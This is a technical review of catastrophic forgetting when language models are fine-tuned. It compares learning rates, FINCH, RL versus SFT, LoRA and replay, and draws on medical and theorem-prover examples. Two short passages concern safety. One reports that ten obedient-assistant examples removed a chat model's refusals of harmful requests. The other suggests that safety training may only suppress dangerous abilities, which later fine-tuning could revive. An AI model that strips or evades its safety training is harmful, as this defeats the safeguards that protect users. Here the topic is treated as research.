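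Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, ran such a control on a much simpler skill. They trained small models to write children's stories, some with plot twists, then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. Finally, they trained these models to write twists again, along with a control model that had never seen a twist. The six fine-tuned models began this last stage at different levels, so the fairest comparison is between the control, which began at 12%, and the two fine-tuned models that began at the same level.

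| Training steps | Lost the skill, model 1 (% of stories with a twist) | Lost the skill, model 2 | Never had the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 30 | 56 | 44 | 31 |
| 300 | 69 | 81 | 44 |
| 3,000 | 75 | 81 | 81 |

The models that had once written twists relearned faster than the control, so some trace of the ability had survived. But the control had more than doubled its own score after 30 steps and had caught up by 3,000. A fast rise alone is therefore poor evidence that an ability survived, and the useful measure is the difference from the control.

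Results from image classifiers may show even more clearly that relearning an ability doesn't prove it was only suppressed. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports results for models labelled "retrained", which in this field usually means trained from scratch without one class of images. One relearning method raised these models' accuracy on the missing class from 0% to between 39% and 86%. If the label has its usual meaning here, the models had no earlier knowledge of that class to recover.

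### Which task does the prompt call for?

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, offer a theory of how a model can keep an ability it no longer shows. A prompt rarely specifies the task exactly, so the model has to infer it. Fine-tuning may leave the old skill intact and change only this inference, so that the model treats more prompts as the task it was fine-tuned on.

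A simple way to write the idea is

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{\tau}p(\tau\mid x)\;p(y\mid x,\tau),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the reply and $\tau$ a possible task. Take a patient who writes only "my chest hurts", and two possible tasks, holding a consultation and answering an exam question. Imagine that the starting model gives the consultation a probability of 0.9 and, in a consultation, asks a question 90% of the time. If it never asks questions in an exam, it asks this patient one with probability $0.9\times0.9=0.81$. Now imagine that medical training lowers the probability of a consultation to 0.05 and changes nothing else. The model asks a question with probability 0.045, although its skill at consultations is the same as before. Erasure would instead lower the second factor, the 90%.

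The theory suggests an easy test: change the prompt and leave the weights alone. Palit and colleagues summarise work by Kotha and colleagues as showing that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities. In *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yang and colleagues restored performance on earlier tasks both by giving the model part of a correct line of reasoning and by adding a meaningless suffix to the instructions. The suffix result is more convincing, because part of a correct line of reasoning can reveal part of the answer.

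A prompt that fails to recover an ability is much weaker evidence than one that succeeds. Goedel-Prover-V2 made almost no valid tool calls even when Chung and colleagues explicitly told it to use tools, yet a short period of training restored them. Fine-tuning may have shifted the model's inference about the task too far for an instruction to reverse, or the researchers may not have found the right prompt.

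### Spurious forgetting

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, call a loss "spurious" when the model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it to the task. They call this lost application of knowledge a decline in "task alignment", which is unrelated to aligning AI with human values.

The main experiment used invented people, so the researchers knew exactly which facts the model had learned. They first trained a small model on statements giving details about 100,000 people, such as their birthdays and employers, and then on questions about the same people. Next, they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of this last stage, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

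At many points during the training, Zheng and colleagues took a copy of the model, trained it for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on that second half was still nearly 100% after the first 150 steps and 96% at the end. Nobody can work out one invented person's birthday from another's, so the answers must still have been in the weights. The experiment is therefore much better evidence of suppression than a recovered benchmark score. It doesn't show that a little data would be enough to repair the model, however, because half of the old questions is a very large set.

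The paper's example from safety training is more dramatic but less convincing. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples of a completely obedient assistant cut the rate at which it resisted harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Fine-tuning it on ten examples of refusals then raised the rate to about 99%. But a model that refused every request, harmful or not, would score 100% on this measure, so the result does not show that the model regained its original ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

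Zheng and colleagues also looked at how the weights changed. The first 150 steps of training on the new people changed the weights in nearly the same directions as the earlier question training had, which suggests that these steps were undoing that training. Later steps changed the weights in other directions, especially in the bottom layers, which are closest to the input. The researchers therefore tried freezing the bottom layers, including the input embeddings.

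| Method | Old questions (% correct) | New questions (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.2 | 99.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 13.5 | 99.9 |
| Subtracting part of the weight change | 22.6 | 99.4 |
| Freezing seven layers and stopping early | 44.2 | 99.9 |
| Keeping 20% of the old questions in training | 76.9 | 99.9 |

Freezing layers helped more than any other method that used no old data, but most of the loss remained. Freezing can also hinder learning. When Zheng and colleagues edited a series of facts in Llama 3 8B, ordinary fine-tuning succeeded on 62% of the edits. Freezing six layers throughout lowered the success rate to 51%, while freezing one layer after the first set of edits raised it to 71%.

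### The case for erasure

Suppression and erasure can happen in the same model at different speeds. In the small networks that Palit and colleagues trained, a shift shared across facts hid the old ones, then partly reversed as training continued on the new facts alone. But changes specific to each fact kept accumulating, and recall then slowly declined. Palit and colleagues regard only this second process as catastrophic.

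They saw the same collapse, partial recovery and slow decline when they taught OLMo 2 1B facts about invented people. When they taught it the manufacturers of real products instead, the old facts never recovered during training. Most of them came back when the researchers removed the strongest direction of change, as described earlier, though someone watching only the scores would probably have called the loss erasure. This edit uses no training data, so it cannot have taught the model the facts again. The recovery is therefore some of the cleanest evidence for suppression, although it covers only fact recall in one fairly small model.

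There are also theoretical reasons to expect real erasure. One route is through limited capacity, as Marek and colleagues found in small, heavily trained models. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, describe another route, in image classifiers. Weight decay, a common part of training, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If nothing in the new data uses the internal signal for an old class, the average signal shrinks by the factor

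$$(1-\eta\lambda)^{n}$$

after $n$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. With typical fine-tuning values of $\eta=10^{-5}$ and $\lambda=0.1$, 10,000 steps would remove only about 1% of the signal. If the formula carries over to language models, weight decay is unlikely to erase much in a normal fine-tuning run.

The best candidate for erasure in Goedel-Prover-V2 is its tool use over several turns. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes one of these tests, in which the user leaves out a key piece of information and the model has to ask for it. Qwen3-32B passed 38.5% of these tasks, and no repaired version of the SFT model passed more than 4.5%. Training on about 120,000 Lean examples left the model at 0.5%, so more data of the same kind did not help.

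Even this does not prove that the ability was erased. The Lean examples include repeated searches but no user who leaves out information, so they gave the model no practice at asking for what is missing. A hundred examples with such users might have restored the ability. The larger Lean sets may also have been a second round of narrow training, which would explain why the score for ordinary multi-turn tasks fell from 27.5% after 1,000 examples to 9.5% after 18,000.

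After the repair, which trained it on 100 examples, the prover also called tools far too often. When no tool was suitable, it correctly made no call in only 22% of cases, compared with 96% before the repair and 80% for Qwen3-32B. The 96% probably didn't reflect skill, because a model that never calls a tool passes this test automatically. *ToLeaP* (2025) lists three small models that scored 0% on every kind of call and 100% on this test. Chung and colleagues attribute the excess calls to the repair set, in which calling a tool was always correct.

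*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) found a similar problem in another model trained to use tools. In its training data, any request on a tool's topic led to a tool call, even if the tool could not do what the user wanted. The paper says that the starting model's judgement in such cases "is overwritten". That may be right, but the score would also drop if the judgement were only suppressed.

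### Telling the two apart

A developer can combine several tests, since each has a different weakness.

| Test | Result that suggests suppression | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt | The ability returns | A hint can supply part of the answer, and a failure proves little |
| Retrain on half of the old facts | The other half returns too | It works only for facts that cannot be inferred from each other |
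| Retrain next to a model that never had the ability | The fine-tuned model learns faster | The two models may differ in other ways |
| Train a simple classifier on the internal states | It can read off the old answers | The network may not be able to use that information |
| Remove part of the weight change | The ability returns without any new data | Removing too much just restores the starting model |

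Lanzillotta and colleagues used the fourth test. They call a loss "shallow" if a simple classifier can still tell the old classes apart using the network's internal states, and "deep" if it cannot. Pretrained networks showed almost no deep forgetting. This method suits image classes better than interviews, because interviews have no single correct question for a classifier to identify.

For skills such as interviewing, the comparison with a control is probably the most useful. Psychologists have measured memory in this way since the nineteenth century, by comparing the effort of relearning with the effort of learning. If the fine-tuned model needs $N_{\text{lost}}$ examples to reach a given score and the control needs $N_{\text{never}}$, the saving is

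$$s=1-\frac{N_{\text{lost}}}{N_{\text{never}}}.$$

Suppose a fine-tuned model needs 100 examples to relearn an ability, and a model that never had the ability needs 2,000. The saving is 95%, so most of the ability probably survived. If the fine-tuned model needs 1,800 examples instead, the saving is 10%, and it is learning almost from scratch.

Nobody seems to have run this test on a medical model's ability to question patients. If the model is weak at this mostly because it had little training in it, there may not be much to recover.

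### Why the difference matters in practice

A better prompt or a small repair set may be enough to restore a suppressed ability. If the ability is erased, the developer has to teach it again with far more data, or go back to the old weights and repeat the domain training more carefully. A developer who used LoRA still has the old weights, but switching off the added weights also removes the new medical knowledge.

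It makes sense to try the easiest repair first, because whether it works matters more to the developer than why the ability was lost. A prompt takes almost no effort, and a hundred good examples take far less work than a new training run. The repair set should include cases where the right action is to ask a question or do nothing, since without such cases Goedel-Prover-V2 learned to call tools far too often. The tests afterwards should cover conversations as well as single replies, because Goedel-Prover-V2 would have looked almost fully repaired if judged only by its single-turn average.

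Suppression is a problem when a developer wants to remove an ability. Jain and colleagues describe fine-tuning as often adding a thin "wrapper" around an existing ability. In one experiment, they took a small network that could count one letter and fine-tuned it to count another. Removing between 5 and 15 neurons restored much of its ability to count the first letter. If safety training works the same way, a dangerous ability may remain in the model, and later fine-tuning on something harmless could accidentally bring it back.

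## Which training choices make the loss larger or smaller?

The learning rate probably matters most. Lowering it, or training on answers the model has just written itself, usually preserves more of the model's other abilities and often reduces performance in the domain only slightly. LoRA helps less than many people think, and the evidence on model size is conflicting.

Ordinary SFT can still cause large losses. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that it lowered general scores by an average of 33.2 percentage points. In one example, SFT raised a model's math accuracy from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model stopped following the prompt's formatting instructions. When a prompt requires both math and a specific format, losing either ability can spoil the whole answer.

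### The learning rate

In *Robust Domain Adaptation for Pre-trained Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models* (2022), a higher learning rate, which makes each training step larger, improved English-to-French medical translations but caused catastrophic forgetting in other language pairs.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, tested this on MedCalc, a set of medical calculations in which the model reads a patient note and works out, for example, a risk score. They trained three small models on about 10,000 worked solutions for up to 20 passes and kept the version of each that did best on MedCalc. The general score in the table is the average of scores for instruction following (IFEval), school mathematics and programming, but Gemma's average excludes programming.

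| Model | MedCalc at rate $10^{-6}$ (%) | General score at $10^{-6}$ (%) | MedCalc at rate $5\times10^{-6}$ (%) | General score at $5\times10^{-6}$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5 | 62.0 | 54.6 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8 | 78.4 | 57.8 | 54.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.9 | 67.3 | 55.1 | 26.6 |
| Average | 53.4 | 69.2 | 55.8 | 38.1 |

On average, the general score was 31 points higher with the smaller rate than with the larger one, and the MedCalc score was 2.4 points lower. In the same study, averaging the weights of each fine-tuned model with those of its starting model gave a general score of 72.7%. If the starting models scored about that, the larger rate lowered the general score by about 35 points and the smaller rate by about 3, so the smaller rate prevented roughly 90% of the loss. The share would be lower if the starting models scored higher.

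The larger rate did less harm on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense. Lin and colleagues suggest that short answers are easier to preserve than long, structured ones. If they are right, a developer who runs only multiple-choice tests could choose too high a rate without noticing.

### Why smaller steps help

In the experiments by Rofin and colleagues described earlier, larger steps did more damage even at the same training loss, so less learning does not fully explain why smaller steps preserve more. To find out why, the researchers examined the first 100 steps. The model's internal representations turned away from those of the starting model roughly in proportion to the learning rate, but the training loss fell less than proportionally. For example, if a step twice as long turns the representations twice as far but lowers the training loss only 1.5 times as much, the model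 drifts a third further for the same amount of learning.

Lin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different route. For a fixed improvement $\Delta$ in the domain, they derive an upper limit on how much worse the model can get at predicting its old data:

$$\text{increase in old loss}\;\le\; k_1\Delta+k_2\Delta^2\lambda.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the effective size of each step, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink the second term but don't change the first, so this limit never reaches zero. It is only a worst case, but it fits the paper's finding that small learning rates did not always remove the loss completely.

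The safe step size also depends on the training answers. Lin and colleagues call a token "hard" if the model gives it a low probability. They estimate that the largest safe step is proportional to $1/\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the number of hard tokens per example, so four times as many hard tokens would halve it. When they trained models to classify shopping results with a bare label and no reasoning, the larger learning rate did about as well as the smaller one. Medical reasoning written by another model may contain many hard tokens, because of unfamiliar conversion factors or an unfamiliar style, so it probably requires smaller steps.

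### Does a small rate teach enough?

In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that a small learning rate could make a model learn much less in the domain. They taught two models facts about 200 invented authors. A small fixed rate nearly eliminated the drop in general test scores, but Qwen3-4B's accuracy on questions about the invented authors rose only from 53.5% to 65.8%. That was less than half the gain from ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which raised it to 83.5%.

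The length of training may explain much of the disagreement. Lin and colleagues trained for 20 passes over the data, or about 12,600 steps, while Prashant and colleagues trained for at most five passes, or about 1,100 steps. A model needs more steps when each one changes it less. The tasks also differ in how much the model can do before fine-tuning. It can already do some medical arithmetic, but it cannot have learned an invented author's birthplace.

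Training for more passes does not always make up for a smaller learning rate. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared rates of $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-5}$. Models trained at the smaller rate forgot less but did not catch up on the target task, even after ten passes. When Lin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight coding model on 395,000 mathematics examples, a rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ gave the best balance between mathematics and other abilities, while $5\times10^{-7}$ limited the improvement in mathematics. They offer no rule for choosing the rate, so a developer has to try several and test both the domain and the other abilities each time.

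### FINCH: small steps when the training loss is high

One alternative is to reduce the influence of hard tokens. Lin and colleagues' method, TALR, multiplies each token's loss by

$$w=p^{1/\tau},$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct token and $\tau$ controls how strong the effect is. With $\tau=1$, a token with a probability of 0.9 keeps 90% of its weight, and one with a probability of 0.05 keeps 5%. At the larger rate, this raised the average general score from 38.1% to 50.2% and lowered the MedCalc score by 1.7 points. But when the hard tokens are the new facts, a method that plays them down teaches the model less.

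Prashant and colleagues therefore leave the tokens alone and change the learning rate during training. Their method, FINCH, repeats these steps:

1. Measure the training loss on the current batch of examples.
2. Update a running average of the loss, made up of 90% of the old average and 10% of the new value.
3. Divide a base rate by the square root of this average.
4. If the result is above $5\times10^{-5}$, use $5\times10^{-5}$ instead.
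5. Update the weights at that rate.

As a formula, the rate at step $i$ is

$$\eta_i=\min\left(\frac{\eta_{\text{base}}}{\sqrt{\bar{\mathcal L}_i+\varepsilon}},\;5\times10^{-5}\right),$$

where $\bar{\mathcal L}_i$ is the running average and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a base rate of $10^{-5}$, an average loss of 4 gives a rate of $5\times10^{-6}$. When the loss has fallen to 0.25, the rate is $2\times10^{-5}$, and at 0.04 it reaches the cap. The developer still has to find a good base rate by trial.

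These results are for the invented authors. The general change is the average over four tests: HellaSwag, WinoGrande (another test of common sense), IFEval and MMLU.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, new facts (% correct) | Qwen3-4B, general change (points) | Llama-3-8B, new facts (% correct) | Llama-3-8B, general change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 53.5 | 0 | 52.8 | 0 |
| Ordinary SFT | 83.5 | −9.6 | 83.3 | −9.0 |
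| Small fixed rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | 69.5 | −1.4 |
| TALR | 62.5 | −2.5 | 63.3 | −4.8 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 | 82.0 | −5.3 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | 84.3 | −1.2 |

Models trained with FINCH learned as much as those trained with ordinary SFT and kept far more of their earlier abilities. Llama-3-8B lost 21.7 points on IFEval with ordinary SFT and none with FINCH. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model favors true answers over common misconceptions, Qwen3-4B lost 13.9 points with ordinary SFT and 2.6 with FINCH. Even with FINCH, though, Qwen3-4B's stated confidence became a less reliable guide to whether its answers were right, which would matter in medicine.

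Prashant and colleagues report that forgetting fell by an average of 93% across two models and three tasks. That figure slightly overstates the improvement because gains on some tests cancel losses on others. For example, Llama's average change of −1.2 points with FINCH includes a 4.2-point loss on HellaSwag and a 2.2-point gain on WinoGrande.

The theory behind FINCH is less convincing than the results. Prashant and colleagues show that the forgetting caused by one step has an upper limit that depends mainly on $\eta\sqrt{\mathcal L}$, because a high training loss allows a large gradient. But their proof is for plain gradient descent, and they trained with a version of Adam, which largely cancels out the gradient's size. When they capped the gradient's size 100 times more tightly than usual, Qwen3-4B still lost an average of 8.3 points, down from 9.6, which is consistent with Adam rescaling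 the gradients.

FINCH may instead work because it starts with small steps, since the training loss is normally highest at the start. Rofin and colleagues found that most of the extra drift from a high learning rate arises early in training, so a long learning-rate warm-up might give some of the same benefit. FINCH also needs tests on models with more than 8 billion weights and on medical conversations.

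### SFT or reinforcement learning?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool calls, using either SFT or RL. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the best trade-offs each method could reach. As the new skill improved, scores on older abilities stayed nearly unchanged with RL but fell with SFT, most sharply in the mathematics experiment.

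Chen and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning improved the target task without a noticeable drop elsewhere, while supervised fine-tuning caused clear losses. They trained each of four Llama and Qwen models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then tested it on the other tasks and on safety.

Both groups compared RL mainly with SFT on answers written by other, stronger models, and both used fairly high learning rates for SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues' lowest was $10^{-5}$, twice the rate that did so much damage on MedCalc. Rates are hard to compare across studies with different batch sizes, but these experiments probably show larger losses than carefully tuned SFT would cause. Shenfeld and colleagues used similar rates for RL, though, so the learning rate cannot fully explain the difference between the two methods.

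### KL divergence

Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how far the model's answers move from those of its starting model. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the fine-tuned model's probability, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}.$$

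The divergence is zero if the two models give every reply the same probability. It grows quickly when the fine-tuned model almost stops giving replies that the starting model often gave.

In a simplified example, an exam question has only three possible replies: a short correct answer, a long correct answer in a textbook style, and a wrong answer. One developer uses RL that rewards any correct answer, and another uses SFT on textbook-style answers.

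| | Short and correct | Long and correct | Wrong | KL divergence from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| After RL | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| After SFT | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 1.76 |

Both fine-tuned models are right 96% of the time, but SFT has moved the model almost three times as far from the original, measured by KL divergence. For the RL model, the divergence is $0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.8}+0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.16}+0.4\log\frac{0.4}{0.04}\approx0.64$. SFT improved the model's answers but also changed its style, which the exam did not require.

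### Why a model's own answers keep it close

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes the difference to the training samples, which SFT draws from the target answers and RL draws from the model being trained.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. RL then pushes the model towards its own distribution with the wrong answers removed and the rest scaled up. In the example, the short answer was five times as likely as the long one before RL, and it still is afterwards. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this target is the closest one possible. If $S$ is the set of correct answers, any distribution $q$ that contains only correct answers satisfies

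$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)=\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid S)\big)-\log\pi(S).$$

The last term does not depend on $q$, so the divergence is smallest when $q$ equals $\pi(\cdot\mid S)$, the model's own distribution over correct answers.

RL's advantage does not seem to come from lowering the probability of wrong answers, which SFT does not train on. Shenfeld and colleagues tested a version of RL that learned only from the model's correct answers, and it preserved old abilities about as well as full RL. A method that learned from other models' right and wrong answers behaved like SFT instead. RL also doesn't need a penalty for drifting from the original model, since these experiments used none.

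The answers also have to come from a recent version of the model. Chen and colleagues had each starting model write answers once, kept the correct ones and ran SFT on them. For a similar gain, this caused a significantly larger loss than RL. Generating new answers at the start of every pass through the data reduced the loss substantially, and it takes less compute than generating them at every step. However, the default learning rate for SFT on the old answers was $10^{-4}$, so a lower rate might also have reduced the loss.

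### How well does divergence predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues tested this idea on a small network that sorts handwritten digits into odd and even. They fine-tuned it with five methods and collected about 500 versions per method, some saved partway through training. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so there were many ways to get a perfect score. They measured forgetting on a second task, recognising clothes. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2=0.96$). The best measure of weight change explained 58%, which fits the earlier point that distance between weights is a poor guide to damage.

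The most persuasive evidence that the choice of labels mattered more than the training method comes from an SFT experiment. The researchers calculated which correct labels would change the network least, and when they ran SFT on those labels, the network forgot even less than it did with RL.

In language models, the same kind of curve explained 71% of the variation. The curve is still useful because a developer can measure the divergence on the new task's prompts without knowing which old abilities are at risk. But it can't show whether the model has lost a particular ability, such as using French or questioning a patient.

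Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, tried to keep a model close to its starting point without RL. They trained an ordinary SFT model, then went back to the starting model and moved it towards the SFT model in stages. At each stage, the target was a blend of the current model's predictions and the SFT model's. In experiments with MedCalc and a set of synthetic mathematics problems, ordinary SFT reduced general performance by over 53%, while the staged method kept the reduction under 5% with nearly the same gains.

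The KL explanation does not easily account for this. Wang and colleagues prove that, with perfect training and enough stages, their model ends up making the same predictions as the SFT model on the training prompts. Its KL divergence on those prompts would then also be the same, so under the KL explanation it should forget as much. Either the method works because training stops before that point, or forgetting also depends on how the model reaches those predictions, as Rofin and colleagues' results suggest.

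### Can heavy RL narrow a model?

RL does not always preserve a model's other abilities. RL on its own made InstructGPT much worse at reading comprehension and translation, even with a penalty for drifting. The rubric-based RL on medical dialogues described earlier also made Qwen3-4B-Instruct communicate less well, even as its total score rose. In both cases another model judged the answers, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues rewarded answers that a program could check. Training on scores from another model can change a model much more than training on a simple check for correctness.

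Chen and colleagues also built a simple mathematical case in which RL should forget more than SFT. They represented a model's behaviour as a single bell curve and trained it towards a new target. For the same gain, the RL-like objective lost 0.70 of the curve's overlap with the old behaviour, and the SFT-like objective lost 0.64. With separate bell curves for old and new behaviour, SFT forgot more, because the RL-like objective could move the new curve and leave the old one largely unchanged. Language models have many kinds of behaviour, so the second case is probably closer to reality. But a model already narrowed by long training on one domain may resemble the first.

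SFT caused the theorem prover to stop calling tools, and further RL on Lean problems alone restored only a little of its tool use. There is little direct evidence on long RL runs in a single domain, and the short runs in these two studies don't establish that long runs would cause little forgetting.

RL also needs a model that sometimes succeeds. Almost none of Qwen3-32B's Lean proofs compiled, so RL would have had very few correct answers to reward. SFT is often the only practical way to begin teaching a model knowledge it lacks entirely.

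### LoRA or full training?

The usual view of LoRA comes from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, a 2024 paper by Biderman and colleagues. The title leaves open whether LoRA forgets less only because it learns less.

In Prashant and colleagues' results on the invented authors, LoRA learned almost as much as ordinary SFT and forgot somewhat less. It scored 1.2 or 1.3 points lower on the new facts, and its average loss on general tests was 23% smaller for Qwen3-4B and 41% smaller for Llama-3-8B. But on TruthfulQA, Qwen3-4B lost more with LoRA (16.4 points) than with ordinary SFT (13.9). FINCH, which trains all the weights, did better than LoRA on both.

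Lin and colleagues' LoRA results look much worse than their full-training results but are less informative. At the same small learning rate, LoRA averaged 18.1% on MedCalc and full training averaged 53.4%. LoRA usually needs a higher rate, and Prashant and colleagues tried nothing below $2\times10^{-4}$, which is 200 times the rate Lin and colleagues used here. Gemma's general score with LoRA was also exactly 12.41% at both of Lin and colleagues' rates, which looks more like a failed run or a scoring problem than forgetting.

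LoRA does not reliably protect against forgetting, but it is still a sensible choice when memory is limited or when a developer wants to be able to switch the domain training off.

### Data, passes and model size

Fine-tuning on even a small dataset can lower a model's performance in many subjects. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) fine-tuned three general models on LIMO, a small set of worked mathematics problems, and scores on MMLU Pro fell in nearly every subject. Llama3-8B-Instruct's score fell by 12.0% in engineering and 5.7% in physics, but by only 0.9% in mathematics and 0.3% in history. Perhaps the training disturbed how the model works through long calculations outside pure mathematics.

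The range of the data may matter more than the amount. Harmon and colleagues compared models given reasoning training on a lot of data and found much more forgetting when the data came only from mathematics or code than when they covered many subjects. The models also differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that changed only the amount of data.

The effect of more passes over the training data depends on the learning rate. At Lin and colleagues' smallest rate, Gemma3-4B reached its best MedCalc score around the twelfth pass and still kept most of its general ability. At higher rates, the model can drift further from its starting point with each extra pass. The copy with the best domain score may not be the best overall, so a developer can save a copy after each pass and choose one using both domain and general tests.

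Studies disagree about whether larger models forget less. Shenfeld and colleagues ran SFT on Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. The larger ones started with better general scores, but all three faced the same trade-off. Harmon and colleagues found that larger models forgot slightly less as a share of what they could lose. In the medical comparison by Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues, however, Apertus-70B lost more than twice as many points on IFEval as Apertus-8B. The learning rate may have differed between those two models, so the result doesn't show that size caused the larger loss, but it does show that a larger model still needs to be tested.

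The length of pretraining may matter too. Springer and colleagues found that models pretrained for longer could end up worse after fine-tuning, an effect they call "catastrophic overtraining". Rofin and colleagues attribute this effect to the usual practice of lowering the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. This leaves the model in a steeper region of the loss, where fine-tuning does more damage. Few medical developers control pretraining, but some companies publish earlier checkpoints, which might be worth trying.

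| Choice | Effect on the loss of other abilities | Effect on domain gain | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | Much smaller | Small cost on MedCalc, large cost for new facts | Strong that it reduces the loss, mixed on the cost |
| FINCH | Much smaller | About the same as ordinary SFT | Good, but from one group and models up to 8B |
| RL with checkable answers, instead of SFT on other models' answers | Much smaller | Similar, if the model sometimes succeeds already | Good for short runs, weak for long ones |
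| SFT on the model's own answers, renewed every pass | Smaller | Depends on how often the model is right | Fairly good |
| LoRA instead of full training | Somewhat smaller, but not on every test | Slightly lower | Limited |
| Training on labels without reasoning | Smaller at higher learning rates | Teaches no reasoning | Limited, from one dataset |
| More data from one narrow field | Probably larger | Usually higher | Moderate, from models that also differ in other ways |
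| More passes | Larger at high rates, small at low rates | Higher up to a point | Limited |
| Larger model | Unclear | Starts from a higher level | Conflicting |

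## Do replayed data and penalties on weight changes prevent the loss?

Replay prevents much of the loss, and sometimes nearly all of it, but probably only for abilities that the replayed examples exercise. A penalty on changes in the model's predictions works at least as well in small models and does not need the original training data. Penalties on changes to individual weights look weaker and are hard to apply to large models.

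### How replay works

Replay means mixing old or general data into the new training data. PPO-ptx, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, is one version of it. A developer of a medical model could proceed as follows:

1. List the abilities to keep, and collect examples that use them.
2. Choose the share $p$ of training that these old examples will take up.
3. For each training example, draw from the old data with probability $p$ and from the medical data otherwise.
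4. Continue until the model has seen the medical data as often as planned.
5. Test both the medical and the old abilities, and adjust $p$.

On average, the model then trains on the loss

$$L_{\text{mix}}=(1-p)\,L_{\text{new}}+p\,L_{\text{old}}.$$

If a share $p$ of the training data is replayed, the model needs $1/(1-p)$ times as many steps to train on the same amount of medical data. A share of 1% adds about 1% to the number of steps, 20% adds 25%, and 50% doubles it.

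Replay should begin at the first step of fine-tuning, because forgetting can happen quickly. When Zheng and colleagues trained a model on data about new invented people, its accuracy on the old ones collapsed within 150 steps.

### How much is enough?

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured the effect of different shares. They pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights, then trained them further on text from 12 domains, using up to 30 million tokens and replay shares from 0 to 5%. The following formula predicted the loss on pretraining text after fine-tuning, with an average error of about 0.5%:

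$$L_{\text{pt}}=L_{\text{pt}}^{0}+A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}}+E.$$

$L_{\text{pt}}^{0}$ is the loss before fine-tuning, $D$ is the number of different fine-tuning tokens, and $N$ is the number of weights. The other letters are constants the researchers fitted for each domain. Forgetting increases with the amount of new data and decreases with model size.

Replay has the same effect in the formula as making the model larger. For biomedical articles from PubMed Central, $B$ is 474 and $\alpha$ is 0.69. A share of 1% therefore multiplies $N$ by $1+4.74=5.74$, which divides the middle term by $5.74^{0.69}\approx3.3$. The fitted constants give these reductions in that term:

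| Fine-tuning text | Reduction with 1% replay (%) | Reduction with 5% replay (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed Central articles | 70 | 89 |
| PubMed abstracts | 76 | 92 |
| Computer code | 82 | 93 |
| Mathematics problems | 96 | 99 |
| Wikipedia | 51 | 76 |

Replay reduces forgetting most when the new text is unlike the pretraining text, as with mathematics problems. It had little effect on how well the models learned the new domain, though it sometimes helped slightly when new data were scarce.

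Bethune and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that 1% replay is enough to prevent forgetting. For their smallest model and 30 million tokens of PubMed Central articles, the formula gives a rise in the old loss of 0.38 nats without replay and 0.16 with 1%. About 0.06 of each figure is the constant $E$, which replay does not reduce. They attribute $E$ to the learning rate, because fine-tuning at a constant rate undoes some of the benefit of lowering the rate at the end of pretraining. For their largest model, the rise is only 0.09 nats without replay.

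The old data also need variety. In one run, the model reached its best point after seeing only about 600,000 old tokens. But when the researchers limited the supply of old text and fine-tuned for a long time, the model overfitted to the repeated passages, and its loss on other pretraining text rose.

These results concern next-token loss on web text, in models that are small by current standards. They do not show that 1% replay would preserve a model's ability to question patients. A model can also forget individual facts despite replay. When Zheng and colleagues kept 20% of the old questions in training, their model still forgot some of the old answers.

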